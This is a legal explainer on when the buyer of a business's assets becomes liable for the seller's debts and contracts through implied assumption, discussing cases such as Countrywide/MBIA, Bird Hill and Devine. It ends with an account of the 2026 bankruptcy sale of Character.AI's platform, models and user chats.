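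Under ordinary contract law, a reply that changes the terms rejects the offer. The date passed without payment. Several weeks later, the man who had signed the investors' letter faxed Schawk on behalf of City Brewery to say that payment would follow once the financing with the new owners closed. The court read the fax as a promise by the old owner to pay out of the sale proceeds. CBC Acquisition had therefore promised nothing, and the court affirmed summary judgment in its favour. CBC Acquisition did not yet exist when the offer was made, since the state received its formation papers about a week later.

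Schawk could have avoided the problem by signing the letter it received, or by naming CBC Acquisition as the payer in its reply. As the party claiming an assumption, Schawk also had the burden of proving one, but neither side gave the court the asset purchase agreement. Schawk relied partly on newspaper and website articles about the brewery's new owners, which the court could not accept as evidence.

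A buyer that does make a promise in a letter is bound only by what it promised. In *Ladjevardian*, the buyer wrote to all the seller's customers that it would take over their credit and debit balances. That letter is good evidence of assumption for a customer with a credit balance, but much weaker evidence for other claimants, such as an injured employee.

The largest dispute over public statements followed Bank of America's purchase of Countrywide, a mortgage lender, in 2008. One of the bank's subsidiaries merged with Countrywide's parent company on July 1. Within days, Countrywide sold assets to other subsidiaries of the bank, and in November it sold nearly everything else. MBIA had insured 15 pools of mortgages that Countrywide had turned into securities. It sued Countrywide, claiming it had been tricked into insuring them, and also sued Bank of America, although the November agreements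 disclaimed Countrywide's liabilities.

MBIA relied on 2010 remarks by the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, that the bank would "pay for the things that Countrywide did" and would "clean it up". The bank answered that "clean it up" referred to the mortgage crisis in general and that nobody had meant to take on every Countrywide debt. MBIA also had a message in which the bank's chief financial officer wrote, before the merger, that the bank would not "explicitly guarantee or assume" the debt of Countrywide's parent company but intended "to see that the debt is satisfied as it comes due".

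That message shows a weakness in the *Ladjevardian* test. A company can intend to pay a debt, for example to protect its reputation or keep lenders calm, without intending to let the creditor sue if it changes its mind. Contract law normally requires an intention to give the creditor that right, but the test, read literally, requires only an intention to pay. In the message, the chief financial officer expressed an intention to pay but disclaimed any intention to give the creditor a right to sue.

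MBIA and the bank both asked for summary judgment, and Bransten denied both motions because the meaning of the statements was a matter for trial. The case is therefore not authority on whether an acquirer's public statements amount to an assumption. The parties settled before a trial on the point. Quinn Emanuel's *Three Landmark Decisions for Insurers and RMBS Investors* (2013), an article by the firm that represented MBIA, credits the ruling with a critical role in the settlement. A statement that falls short of proving an assumption can thus still cost a buyer money, since it may allow the claim to go to trial.

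Another insurer, Ambac, sued over the same transactions, and Justice Bransten (2015) again denied the bank summary judgment on implied assumption in *Ambac Assur. Corp. v Countrywide Home Loans*. The bank appealed, so anyone citing the 2015 ruling should first check the New York Appellate Division's *Ambac Assur. Corp. v Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (2017).

Taking over the seller's records or reputation is much weaker evidence than a promise. Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026* (2026) cites *Aluminum Line Products v. Brad Smith Roofing*, a 1996 Ohio decision, for the rule that a buyer who purchases a list of the seller's warranties does not, by that alone, assume the duty to honour them. A buyer might want the list to find customers who own the product and may soon need a new one. The buyer in that case had competed with the seller and, as Calabrese noted when distinguishing it from the accountant's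 case, none of the seller's shareholders became shareholders in the buyer.

### Knowledge, price, insurance, reliance and a shell seller

A buyer is unlikely to have intended to pay a debt it never knew about. Fiddler and Birch describe a case in which a paint company, EZ Paintr, kept using the seller's sales agent at the same commission. When the agent sued on its old contract, a federal court in Michigan granted EZ Paintr summary judgment. EZ Paintr had not known about that contract, and there was no evidence that the two had ever discussed it.

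Proof that a buyer knew about a debt is, by itself, weak evidence that the buyer assumed it. Buyers examine a seller's debts before signing, partly to decide which to refuse, so a careful buyer knows about most of the liabilities it has declined.

A low price can suggest that the buyer expected to pay the seller's debts. If a business is worth $500,000 and owes suppliers $120,000, a buyer who pays $380,000 may have deducted the suppliers' bills. But the seller may also have accepted less in order to sell quickly. The inference is stronger if a draft or spreadsheet shows the deduction, or if the price is zero, as it was in *Gabel*.

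Paying fair value is not a reliable defence. Bank of America argued that Countrywide had received fair value for its assets, so creditors had lost nothing. Bransten treated this as irrelevant because the bank could cite no New York case in which fair value was a factor in de facto merger or assumption. Fair value is still relevant to whether the seller became a shell.

A buyer's continued insurance against claims over the seller's old products is ambiguous evidence of assumption, for the same reason as an indemnity. The buyer might be preparing to pay those claims, or might only fear that a court will hold it liable for them. A letter in which the buyer tells a claimant that its insurer will handle the claim would be better evidence, because the buyer is addressing the person who wants to be paid.

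States differ on whether the creditor must have relied on the buyer's conduct. Bank of America argued that because implied assumption is a contract claim, MBIA had to show reliance. Bransten found that the argument "has facial appeal but no support" in the cases on successor liability, which concern the buyer and seller rather than the creditor. In a 2004 Pennsylvania lease case, by contrast, the landlord had let the old tenant go because the buyer was paying the rent, and the court counted this in the landlord's favour.

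Even in New York, a creditor should keep a record of its reliance, because under the rule in *Olson* that reliance can stop the buyer and seller from cancelling an assumption. A supplier that extends credit, stops pursuing the seller or releases a lien should therefore write to the buyer at the time and explain why.

*Ladjevardian* suggests that a court is more likely to find an implied assumption if the sale leaves the seller a "mere shell" and its creditors without a remedy. This is the oddest factor on the list, because the seller's lack of assets does not prove that the buyer intended to assume its liabilities. The factor seems to reflect sympathy for the creditor more than evidence of an agreement. At most it helps to explain the other evidence, since a buyer that reassures suppliers while knowing that the seller has no money must realise whom the suppliers expect to pay.

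Whether a seller is a shell can be hard to decide. After the November sales, Countrywide's parent kept about $8 billion of assets and its main lending company about $6.3 billion. MBIA replied that these were mostly loans "too toxic" to move and that the companies' debts offset them. For instance, one balance of $5.1 billion was offset by a liability of $5.4 billion. Bransten agreed that it makes little sense to count assets without the debts attached to them, and left the question for trial.

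### What a disclaimer does

Some courts hold that a clause refusing all unlisted liabilities defeats an assumption claim. In *Morales v. City of New York* (Battaglia, 2007), a police detective said that a tranquilizer gun had injured him when it misfired in 2004. Palmer Chemical had made and sold the gun in 1976. In 1997 a new company, Cap-Chur, bought Palmer's tranquilizer business and agreed to assume only the royalties Palmer owed to some inventors. Justice Battaglia held that this clause defeated the claims of both express and implied assumption.

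Cap-Chur's website had described it as founded more than 50 years earlier by Palmer's owner, and its catalogue had claimed that "for years we have manufactured our equipment". Claims about a company's history are not an offer to pay its debts, and Battaglia mentioned this evidence only in connection with de facto merger, which the court left open.

Other courts let strong evidence of the buyer's intent override a disclaimer. In both Countrywide cases, Bransten relied on *Marenyi v. Packard Press*, a 1994 New York federal decision holding that an express disclaimer does not by itself protect the buyer if other facts show that the buyer meant to pay the seller's debts.

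The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. The detective and his allies pointed to no fact suggesting that Cap-Chur had agreed to take on injury claims, so Battaglia had nothing to weigh against the clause. A disclaimer records what the buyer intended on the day it signed. If the buyer then pays the debt every month for a year, the creditor can argue that it later changed its mind, and the earlier disclaimer does not disprove that. The argument is weaker for payments that started before the signing, since the disclaimer is the later and more formal statement.

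A buyer can take on a limited duty to the seller's customers without weakening its disclaimer. In 1962 Hobam bought a meat grinder manufacturer's business and agreed to pay for normal servicing of machines already sold. The seller agreed to indemnify Hobam for product liability on those machines. Six years later a grinder from 1948 injured Douglas Shane. In *Shane v. Hobam, Incorporated*, Judge Higginbotham (1971) held that the agreement did not show that Hobam intended to assume claims like Shane's, since the indemnity plainly left their final cost with the seller.

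But Higginbotham did not dismiss the whole case. Hobam had carried on the business under its old name, and Higginbotham wanted to know whether it had serviced this grinder or learned that the model was defective. If so, it might have had a duty to warn Shane. That duty would come from the buyer's own conduct after closing, so a disclaimer of the seller's liabilities would not remove it.

### Whether the buyer's promise has to be in writing

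Under the statute of frauds, every buyer in these cases could ask the creditor to produce a signed promise. The statute dates from seventeenth-century England, and American states have kept it in various forms. It requires a signed writing for certain promises, including a promise to pay someone else's debt. This is because people often make casual assurances on behalf of a friend or relative, and creditors can easily exaggerate them afterwards.

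The buyer in *Gabel* raised this defence and lost on two grounds. First, Judge Gavin held that the bill of sale was a sufficient writing because it listed "contracts" among the things the buyer acquired, and a promissory note is a contract. Second, Gavin held that the promise was enforceable even without a writing under the "leading object" or "main purpose" exception. This exception covers someone who promises to pay another's debt mainly to serve their own business or financial interest, and it applied because the buyer wanted the construction business for itself.

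The second ground is much stronger. The word "contracts" appeared in a list of assets the seller was transferring, alongside trademarks and copyrights. A seller does not own a promissory note it has signed, because the right to payment belongs to the lender. If "contracts" in a list of assets were always enough, the buyer of nearly any business would have put all the seller's loans in writing without realizing it. The seller's other words and the email make the result in *Gabel* reasonable, but a higher court may well prefer the second ground.

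More generally, under section 123 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a promise made to a debtor to pay what that debtor owes falls outside this part of the statute of frauds, which protects people who guarantee a debt to a creditor. A buyer that tells the seller "I will pay your suppliers" has made its promise to the debtor, so this part of the statute does not require a signed writing when a supplier sues on it. If the buyer made the promise directly to the supplier, the supplier needs either a signed writing or the main purpose exception. Carpenter could probably have used the exception, because New Age wanted him to keep its machines running.

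The defence is therefore a poor substitute for a written reservation. It works best for someone with little to gain personally, such as a seller's relative who tells a worried lender that everything will be fine.

### Texas requires an express assumption

In Texas, most of this evidence cannot establish an assumption. Under section 10.254(b) of the state's Business Organizations Code, someone who acquires a company's property is not responsible for any liability that is "not expressly assumed by the person", unless another statute expressly provides otherwise. Long traces the provision to an earlier corporations statute, which a Texas appeals court read in 1986 as ruling out de facto merger.

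A Texas buyer that pays a supplier's old bills for a year, books them as its own and reassures the supplier in general terms should therefore avoid liability for the supplier's debt, provided it never says it is taking on that debt. Long points out that the statute does not define "expressly" and quotes a dictionary definition, "not left to inference". That definition fits the statute's purpose but leaves room for argument about broad or careless wording. The buyer in *Gabel* proposed by email to "assume" the seller's accounts payable, which might count as express in Texas too if a court treated the email as part of the deal.

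The protection has other limits. The provision refers to liabilities of a "domestic entity", which in the Code means one governed by Texas law, so it may not cover someone who buys from a Delaware company. It also doesn't mention writing, and an oral promise can be express, as the majority in *Carpenter* assumed when it let Carpenter try to prove one. A buyer facing such a claim would have to rely on the statute of frauds. A creditor can also sue on a new promise the buyer made in return for new services, because that is the buyer's own debt. Texas also has a separate statute on fraudulent transfers, which creditors can use whether or not the buyer assumed anything.

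### How often creditors succeed

The case counts that Hirschoff and colleagues published do not show how often implied assumption succeeds. Chambers says that Ohio has little case law on assumption of liabilities. Any rate taken from published decisions would also be hard to interpret, because creditors with good evidence tend to settle, as MBIA did, and many published rulings decide only whether to hold a trial.

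The facts of the reported cases are a better guide than a percentage. The buyers held liable in *Gabel* and *Mohammadpour* had paid on a debt of known size for a year or more and then stopped. Schawk, which never received a payment, lost. A creditor with no payments or letter from the buyer, and a clear disclaimer against it, would probably do better to argue de facto merger or mere continuation, or to pursue the seller's remaining money.

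### Paying an old bill without assuming the debt

Buyers often have sound reasons to pay part of a seller's debt. Suppose the pump maker owes a castings supplier $100,000, and the supplier will not ship to the new owner until it gets some of the money. The buyer declined to assume the debt in the asset purchase agreement, but it needs the castings. If it pays $5,000 a month without comment and records the whole debt in its accounts, it will have paid $60,000 after a year, and a court could well infer that it owes the other $40,000.

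The buyer can prevent its payments from being treated as an assumption by sending the supplier a letter before the first payment. It might read: "We will pay $30,000 toward the seller's account in six instalments, in return for your continued supply. We do not assume the rest of that account, and no payment changes this." The supplier should countersign. The buyer should pay no more than $30,000, because New Age weakened its case by paying more than the limit it claimed. The buyer's books should record only the $30,000, as a cost of securing supply.

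Fiddler and Birch go further and suggest that the buyer ask a creditor, before any negotiation, to sign an agreement waiving any claim of implied assumption and accepting that the creditor cannot rely on the buyer's conduct when releasing the seller. They also recommend a clause in the asset purchase agreement requiring any amendment to be in a signed writing. That clause helps against the argument that buyer and seller later changed the deal, but it does not bind a creditor who claims the buyer made it a direct promise, so the buyer still needs the creditor's signed waiver.

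The buyer also has to control what its managers say. A purchasing manager who emails "don't worry, we'll take care of it" may mean only next week's order. The buyer should tell its staff which bills it has agreed to pay and give them a standard reply that sends questions about old debts to the seller.

Before shipping again, a creditor should ask the buyer for a written promise to pay the seller's full old balance. The promise should state the amount and the buyer's exact legal name, and someone with authority to sign for the buyer should sign it. If the buyer refuses, the creditor finds out while it can still withhold its goods. If the buyer agrees, the creditor has an express promise and no longer needs to prove an implied assumption.

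## When a buyer keeps using the seller's contracts

A supplier with an unpaid invoice wants the buyer to pay for something the seller has already received. A landlord or sales agent often wants more, because its contract was still running when the business was sold. If the buyer keeps using the building or the agent, the landlord or agent may argue that the buyer has assumed the whole contract, including terms that will cost the buyer money years later.

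Suppose the pump maker rented a warehouse for $10,000 a month and had 30 months left on the lease at closing. The buyer moves in, pays the rent for five months and leaves. If the buyer paid only for its use of the space, it owes nothing more. If it assumed the lease, it could owe as much as $250,000 for the other 25 months, though usually less if the landlord finds a new tenant.

### Taking the benefits with knowledge of the terms

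Under Massachusetts law, a company that accepts the benefits of a contract while knowing its terms gives the other party a prima facie case of implied assumption, meaning enough evidence to win unless the company rebuts it. Judge Howard stated this rule for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, in *Devine & Devine Food Brokers, Inc. v. Wampler Foods, Inc* (Howard, 2002).

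The rule comes from disputes unlike an ordinary asset sale. Howard cited the First Circuit's *Framingham Savings Bank v. Szabo* (1980), in which George Sulak had bought a lumber business and was running it through a new company. The company did not legally exist until October 1975 because the state had rejected its papers. By then a bank had lent it money for a truck and an Audi, with a right to take them if it did not repay. When the company went bankrupt, its trustee argued that it could not have agreed to the bank's terms before it existed. The court held that the bank's offer had stayed open and that the company, once formed, accepted it by using the vehicles and paying instalments.

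That reasoning does not fit most asset sales, because a landlord who signed a lease with the seller has offered nothing to the buyer. The court also mentioned a theory that Oliver Wendell Holmes sketched in 1902, when he was chief justice of Massachusetts. Under that theory, someone who accepts property knowing the owner's terms for giving it up may, by accepting it, commit to performing those terms.

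In *Albiani v. Loudd* (1976), the Massachusetts Appeals Court applied Holmes's idea to a restaurant lease. Henry Albiani agreed with Rommie Loudd to give up his interest in the lease for $8,000 a year for life. A company that Loudd and others had formed took the lease directly from Albiani, paid him until January 1972 and then stopped. The company had not signed the agreement, but its founders knew that the lease came with the payments, so the court required the company to pay. The company argued that it owed at most the reasonable value of the lease, which Albiani had not proved. The court rejected this because the company had known the price when it accepted the lease. A landlord or agent who proves an implied assumption can thus recover what the contract provides, even if the market value is lower.

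In both cases the new company's founder had negotiated the old contract, so the company clearly knew the terms. An unrelated buyer may not have read the contract.

It is also harder to tell whether an unrelated buyer is taking a contract's benefits or merely doing business with the same people. A useful test, from the Oregon Supreme Court's *Kunzman v. Thorsen* (1987), is whether the newcomer exercises rights that the contract gives. The defendants in that case had taken over the original purchaser's contract to buy land in instalments. They mortgaged the land, rented out pasture and sold parcels that the contract entitled them to have released, and their lawyer threatened to sue for more parcels. When they stopped paying in 1984, they argued that they had never assumed the contract, but the court disagreed.

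By that test, a buyer is using the seller's old supply contract if it insists on a discount available only under that contract, but not if it orders castings from the same supplier at list price.

### Whether accepting an assignment is a promise to perform

The asset purchase agreement itself often transfers the contract. Lawyers call a transfer of contract rights an assignment and a handover of duties a delegation. An agreement may assign "all contracts of the business" to the buyer without making clear who must perform them.

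Under section 328 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a buyer who accepts an assignment of "the contract", or of "all my rights under the contract", promises the seller to perform the remaining duties, unless the language or the circumstances indicate otherwise. A bank that takes a contract as security for a loan, for example, makes no such promise. The other party to the contract is an intended beneficiary of the buyer's promise and so can enforce it.

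Section 2-210 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has enacted in some form, has almost the same rule for sales of goods. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, either the seller of the business or the other party to the contract can enforce the buyer's promise.

The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, started from the opposite presumption in *Langel v. Betz* (1928). Two men had agreed in 1925 to buy some land, and their rights passed through another person to Isidor Betz. Betz asked to postpone the closing because a title company had not finished its report. The landowner brought the deed on the new date, but Betz did not appear. The landowner won an order forcing Betz to complete the purchase, but the Court of Appeals reversed it.

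The court held that merely accepting an assignment is not a promise to perform. The landowner had to show that the circumstances of the assignment, or Betz's later dealings, amounted to one. Betz's request for more time was an "equivocal act", because he might only have wanted to decide whether to buy. Suing to enforce the contract would have bound him to perform it. The court left open whether demanding performance as a right, without suing, would have the same effect.

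*Langel* and section 328 conflict less directly than lawyers sometimes suggest. The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatement*, expressed no opinion on whether section 328's presumption applies to someone who takes over a contract to buy land, as Betz did, though it doubted whether the older land cases reflect what people usually intend. For goods, the statute has displaced *Langel* even in New York. A New York buyer that accepts "all contracts" without qualification has therefore probably promised to perform the pump maker's castings contract, but it is much less clear whether it has promised to perform a consulting contract.

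In *Kunzman*, the Oregon Supreme Court took a middle position. It presumed that an assignee who accepts a broadly worded assignment and then exercises the contract's rights intended to take on its duties, unless evidence shows a different intention. The defendants argued that they would not have wanted the duties in their situation, but the court found this insufficient because they had never tried to disclaim them.

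*Kunzman* and the Massachusetts cases also differ on who receives the promise. In Oregon, the buyer's conduct helps show what it promised the seller, and the other party to the contract enforces that promise as a beneficiary. In the Massachusetts cases, using the benefits created a new contract directly between the user and the other party. A refusal to assume the contract in the asset purchase agreement is a strong answer to the Oregon argument but a weaker one to the Massachusetts argument, because a landlord who has never seen the refusal can judge the buyer only by what it does and says.

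If the buyer has not used the contract, the wording of the asset purchase agreement usually determines whether the buyer assumed it. In *501 Fifth Ave. Co. LLC v Frawley* (Appellate Division, First Department, 2026), a landlord sued the buyers of a tenant's business under an office lease that had about 18 months left at the time of the sale. The buyers had never occupied the office. The agreement transferred leases of equipment and other personal property, along with contracts used in the business's operations. The court held that by specifying equipment leases, the parties had excluded leases of real property.

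### The courier's building, the food broker and the paint agent

In *Bird Hill Farms, Inc. v. United States Cargo & Courier Service, Inc.* (2004), a Superior Court of Pennsylvania case, U.S. Cargo bought the assets of Courier Unlimited in June 1995 and moved into Courier's building in Harrisburg. Courier had rented the building from Bird Hill for three years from March 1995 at $3,600 a month. The asset purchase agreement required Courier to obtain the landlord's consent to transfer the lease, and U.S. Cargo would take the lease only if it could negotiate acceptable terms.

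The negotiations failed. Meanwhile U.S. Cargo ran the same business from the building for 11 months. It paid the rent on time, put the utilities in its own name and installed the fire extinguishers that the lease required. In May 1996 it left without notice, and Bird Hill did not have a new tenant until December.

Bird Hill sued for $75,600 in rent, repairs and maintenance, which equals the rent for the 21 months left on the lease. The judges found no authoritative Pennsylvania decision on implied assumption, and decisions elsewhere conflicted. They considered whether the buyer's conduct showed an intention to assume the lease, whether the landlord had relied on that conduct, and whether the buyer's representatives had admitted liability. There was no admission, but the conduct and the reliance were enough for Bird Hill to win without a trial. The two sides had agreed on damages of $63,371.81,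 well above the roughly $39,600 U.S. Cargo had paid in rent.

U.S. Cargo could not recover any of this from Courier. Courier's indemnity covered breaches of its own promises in the asset purchase agreement, and the court found none. Although Bird Hill had never consented in writing, it had accepted the transfer by dealing with U.S. Cargo as its tenant. The court also held that Bird Hill had released Courier, because it had sent U.S. Cargo all its letters about the lease and planned improvements.

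The decision is open to criticism. A company that pays rent while bargaining over a lease may be paying only for the space it is using, just as Betz may only have wanted time to think. U.S. Cargo had also made its acceptance of the lease conditional in its agreement with Courier. But the opinion mentions no letter telling Bird Hill that the rent was for anything other than the existing lease, and U.S. Cargo probably lost because it didn't send one.

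*Devine* involved a Massachusetts food broker, Devine, that had sold poultry products for Cuddy Farms since 1984. Its contract entitled it to a substantial severance payment if Cuddy ended the arrangement. In 1994 Wampler Foods bought Cuddy's food division for about $72 million in cash and shares. The asset purchase agreement specified the liabilities Wampler was assuming, and the Devine contract was not among them.

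Wampler then chose Devine to represent both companies' brands in New England and wrote that their new agreement superseded any contract with Cuddy. When Wampler and Devine met, Devine insisted that Wampler was bound by the severance promise, and Wampler denied it. They reached what the court called a "stand off" and kept working together. In a January 1995 letter, Wampler expanded Devine's territory and repeated that this was their only brokerage agreement. Wampler paid Devine on its own schedules. A new appointment letter in 1997 contained no severance term, and Devine did not ask for one. Wampler ended the arrangement in May 1998 and later offered $50,000.

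Wampler knew about the old contract, adopted many of its terms and wanted Devine's services, but it won without a trial because it had told Devine several times that it was not taking over the contract. Devine's refusal to accept this did not add a severance term to the new contract. Devine also claimed that Wampler's conduct was an unfair trade practice, but Howard wrote that it is not necessarily unfair "to get the better of the bargain", and Wampler had been open about what it wanted. Devine also sued Cuddy, but the trial court dismissed that claim as too late.

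EZ Paintr, the paint company that kept its seller's sales agent on at the old commission, won for a different reason. According to Fiddler and Birch, the seller was Adams Brush Manufacturing, and EZ Paintr kept its agent, Phase III Marketing, for sales to one customer. EZ Paintr later dropped Phase III and dealt with the customer directly, and Phase III claimed commissions under its contract with Adams.

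The same agent kept doing the same work at the same rate, which looks like strong evidence of a continuing contract. But EZ Paintr did not know about the contract, its representatives said they did not think it bound them, and the asset purchase agreement did not mention it. The federal court was in Michigan, where implied assumption depends on the language of an assignment and the surrounding circumstances (*Keyes v. Scharer*, Mich. Ct. App. 1968). Phase III could point to very little in either that supported assumption.

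| Case | Did the buyer know the terms? | What it told the other party | Reliance by the other party | Did the old contract bind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bird Hill* (2004) | Yes, it was trying to change them | Apparently nothing about the basis on which it paid | The landlord treated the buyer as its only tenant | Yes |
| *Devine* (2002) | Yes | Several times, that a new agreement replaced the old one | None that the court discussed | No |
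| *Phase III* (2000) | No | Nothing, since they never discussed the contract | None | No |

### Knowledge, notice and reliance

The argument that a buyer assumed a contract is very weak if the buyer didn't know its terms, because nobody can agree to terms they have never heard of. A buyer would still be unwise to avoid reading the seller's contracts, since it would be paying for a business without knowing what it could lose. It may also learn the terms through the people it hires. In *Framingham*, the First Circuit presumed that the company knew the bank's terms because its president had negotiated them. A court might reason similarly about a buyer that hires the seller's owner to run the business, though a junior clerk's knowledge should count for less.

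U.S. Cargo and Wampler both knew the old terms and kept dealing with the same counterparty, so knowledge cannot explain why U.S. Cargo lost and Wampler won. The clearest difference is that Wampler told Devine on what basis they were dealing, while U.S. Cargo had reserved its position only in its agreement with Courier. *Progressive Septic v. SeptiTech*, a 2011 decision by a federal court in Maryland, supports the same distinction. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, a company that bought a maker of septic systems declined to take on the maker's distribution agreements, then offered one distributor a non-exclusive arrangement in place of its exclusive one. The buyer did not have to continue under the old agreement, even though it had kept the seller's trade name and several of its managers.

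The type of contract probably mattered too. A broker can start working for a new client on new terms at any time, and Wampler's own payment schedules suggested that Devine had done so. U.S. Cargo, by contrast, occupied a building already under lease and did several things the lease required of a tenant. A buyer of leased premises therefore needs to be more explicit than one that keeps an agent.

Reliance is the least certain of the differences. Bird Hill accepted U.S. Cargo's rent without invoking its right to end the lease over an unapproved transfer, and it treated Courier as no longer involved. But the court did not closely examine what Bird Hill would have done otherwise. Fiddler and Birch put more weight on Bird Hill's release of Courier, noting that Phase III took no similar step. Notice also affects reliance. After Wampler's letters, Devine could hardly have said it was working in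 the belief that the severance term still applied.

### If the buyer wants the service without the old terms

A buyer is safest if it agrees on new terms, or gets the signed waiver that Fiddler and Birch recommend, before using the property or service. A buyer running a business often cannot wait that long. In that case, it should write to the other party before the first use, rejecting the old contract and stating the temporary terms. The warehouse buyer could write: "We have not taken over your lease with the seller. We will use the warehouse from July 1 month to month, at $10,000 a month, and either of us may end this on 30 days' notice."

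The buyer should ask the landlord to sign the letter. If the landlord refuses but accepts the money, the buyer at least has evidence like Wampler's. Wampler also restated its position when it changed Devine's work, and a buyer should do the same whenever it adds territory, space or products.

The buyer must then act consistently with the letter. It should pay on its own schedule where it can, and it should not use renewal options, price caps or exclusive rights that only the old contract provides. A buyer that declines to assume a below-market lease may have to pay the market rent, and the landlord may ask it to leave on short notice. A buyer that cannot accept those risks should assume the lease expressly and negotiate a lower price for the business.

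The asset purchase agreement needs matching wording, because the letter does not control what the buyer promised the seller. It should say that using a contract after the closing does not amount to assuming it unless the contract is on the final schedule, and it should require the seller to indemnify the buyer for claims under unscheduled contracts. U.S. Cargo's indemnity did not help because it covered only Courier's breaches. Sellers will reasonably resist paying for damage that the buyer causes by leaving a building without notice, so the parties might limit the indemnity to amounts the seller would have owed anyway.

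### If the other party wants the old terms to bind

Phase III's weakest point was that it never raised its contract. A landlord, agent or supplier that hears of a sale should immediately send the buyer the complete contract, including all amendments, and keep proof of delivery. The buyer then can't claim ignorance of the contract, and anything it does under the contract afterwards is stronger evidence of assumption.

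The seller's counterparty should ask the buyer for a signed assumption while the buyer still needs its cooperation. In *Albiani*, the restaurant's landlord consented to the lease transfer in a document requiring the new company to "promptly and faithfully perform" the tenant's obligations. Bird Hill had similar leverage because Courier could not transfer the lease without written consent. If Bird Hill had demanded an assumption in return for that consent, it might have avoided more than seven years of litigation.

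Section 2-210 gives a supplier of goods further protection. Under West Virginia's version, if one party to a contract delegates its duties, the other may treat this as reasonable grounds for insecurity and demand assurances from the new party without losing its rights against the original one.

If the buyer replies that a new agreement has replaced the old one, objecting is not enough. Devine objected in person, then worked for more than three years under letters that contradicted its position. It should have either refused further work until Wampler accepted the severance term or named a price for giving the term up. Refusing work is expensive for a broker that depends on the client, and Devine may have decided that the commissions were worth more than the term.

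The other party should also preserve its claim against the seller. It can write to the seller that accepting rent or orders from the buyer does not release the seller, and send the seller copies of later letters about the contract. It should check the deadline for suing the seller, and sue or get a written extension before then. Devine lost its claim against the buyer, Wampler, on the merits, and its claim against the seller, Cuddy, because it sued too late.

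## The 2026 bankruptcy sale of Character.AI's models and platform

In most of the disputes so far, judges decided years after the closing whether a liability had moved to the buyer. A buyer of a bankrupt company's assets can ask a judge to settle much of that question before the closing. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, is now selling its business this way. Its assets include AI models and millions of users' private chats, and those with claims or complaints against it include users' families and state governments.

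### From the petition to the winning bid

Character.AI's users create AI characters and talk to them. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). Other families sued too, and several states began investigations. Of 28 potential buyers, only one made an offer, and the company could not use it. Its banker blamed the litigation and the regulators (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*).

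On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware. A day later it had an agreement with Disney, which offered $20 million for certain claims and a perpetual, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. The claims are the company's own rights to sue, so they are assets. Because the license is non-exclusive, the company could still sell the same technology to someone else.

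The court's order of November 4 set the rules for an auction and made Disney the "stalking horse", a lead bidder whose offer others must beat. On November 14 Character.AI chose another lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, for everything outside Disney's deal. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge accepted this bidder only after Character.AI agreed to name the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

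Smirks and Pangs had opened with a bid of $10 million. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won the platform, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and that Disney won its license for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. Neither sale is final. The court will consider both at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close them around December 31.

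Disney also plans to hire most of the staff. If both sales close, Character Technologies will be a shell with the sale proceeds and its old debts.

### How a free-and-clear order changes the assumption question

In an ordinary asset purchase, the buyer can take on a liability by contract or by "operation of law," according to a chart by the law firm Orrick. A buyer that refuses a liability in writing can therefore still be held responsible for it under the doctrines of de facto merger or mere continuation. A free-and-clear order can bar claims under those doctrines, because a court order binds creditors who had proper notice, including those who signed no agreement.

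Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, a court can approve a sale of property free of other people's interests in it on any of five grounds, including that the holder of the interest consents or could be forced to accept money instead. Because consent is one of the grounds, a creditor has reason to watch the sale rules closely. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a clause treating silence as consent was removed from Character.AI's rules in early November. Courts often infer consent from a failure to object even without such a clause, so a creditor should still object in writing.

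The most obvious "interest" in property is a lien. The Third Circuit, whose rulings bind the Delaware bankruptcy court, read the word much more broadly in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003). TWA had settled a sex discrimination suit by promising travel vouchers to flight attendants, and other employees had discrimination complaints pending when American Airlines bought its assets. The court held that American took the assets free of both the voucher and discrimination claims, because they arose from the business TWA ran with those assets. It added that the attendants and employees could have been required to accept money for their claims, and that letting them collect from American would have put them ahead of creditors with equal or better claims.

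Suppose a family has a $2 million claim against Character Technologies, and the bankruptcy pays unsecured creditors 20 cents on the dollar. With the order, the family would receive only $400,000. Without it, the family could also argue that the buyer is a mere continuation of the company because it has the same app, brand, models and users. It might then collect the other $1.6 million from the buyer in a state as receptive to that argument as New York was in the Hunter Boot case.

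As with the $5 million promise in the earlier example, the other creditors gain if the buyer doesn't have to lower its price to account for the claim. The Character.AI auction is consistent with this, since a company that had found no usable offer now has two bids worth over $52 million. But Disney's interest and the public auction probably raised the price too. The families also did not choose to give up a claim against the buyer in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

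A bankruptcy sale order does not block every claim against the buyer. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York refused to enforce General Motors' 2009 sale order against owners with claims over defective ignition switches, because the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had not given those owners proper notice. A sale order also does not protect a buyer from liability for its own conduct after the closing.

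The other exception is assumed liabilities, which the drafter controls. The order usually frees the assets from everything except what the buyer has agreed to take on, so assumption is almost the only way to hold the buyer to an old debt. Assumption is hard to prove from vague wording because the Third Circuit required clear language in the Weinstein case. A promise that the buyer makes to a creditor after the closing is a new debt, which the order does not cancel.

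### What the buyer agreed to take

*Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assets Smirks and Pangs chose in November include the website and apps, "all AI models and weights", users' account information and chats, nine patents and the brand. The buyer would also take over 55 contracts. The company described the assumed liabilities only as "certain specified liabilities", including cure costs.

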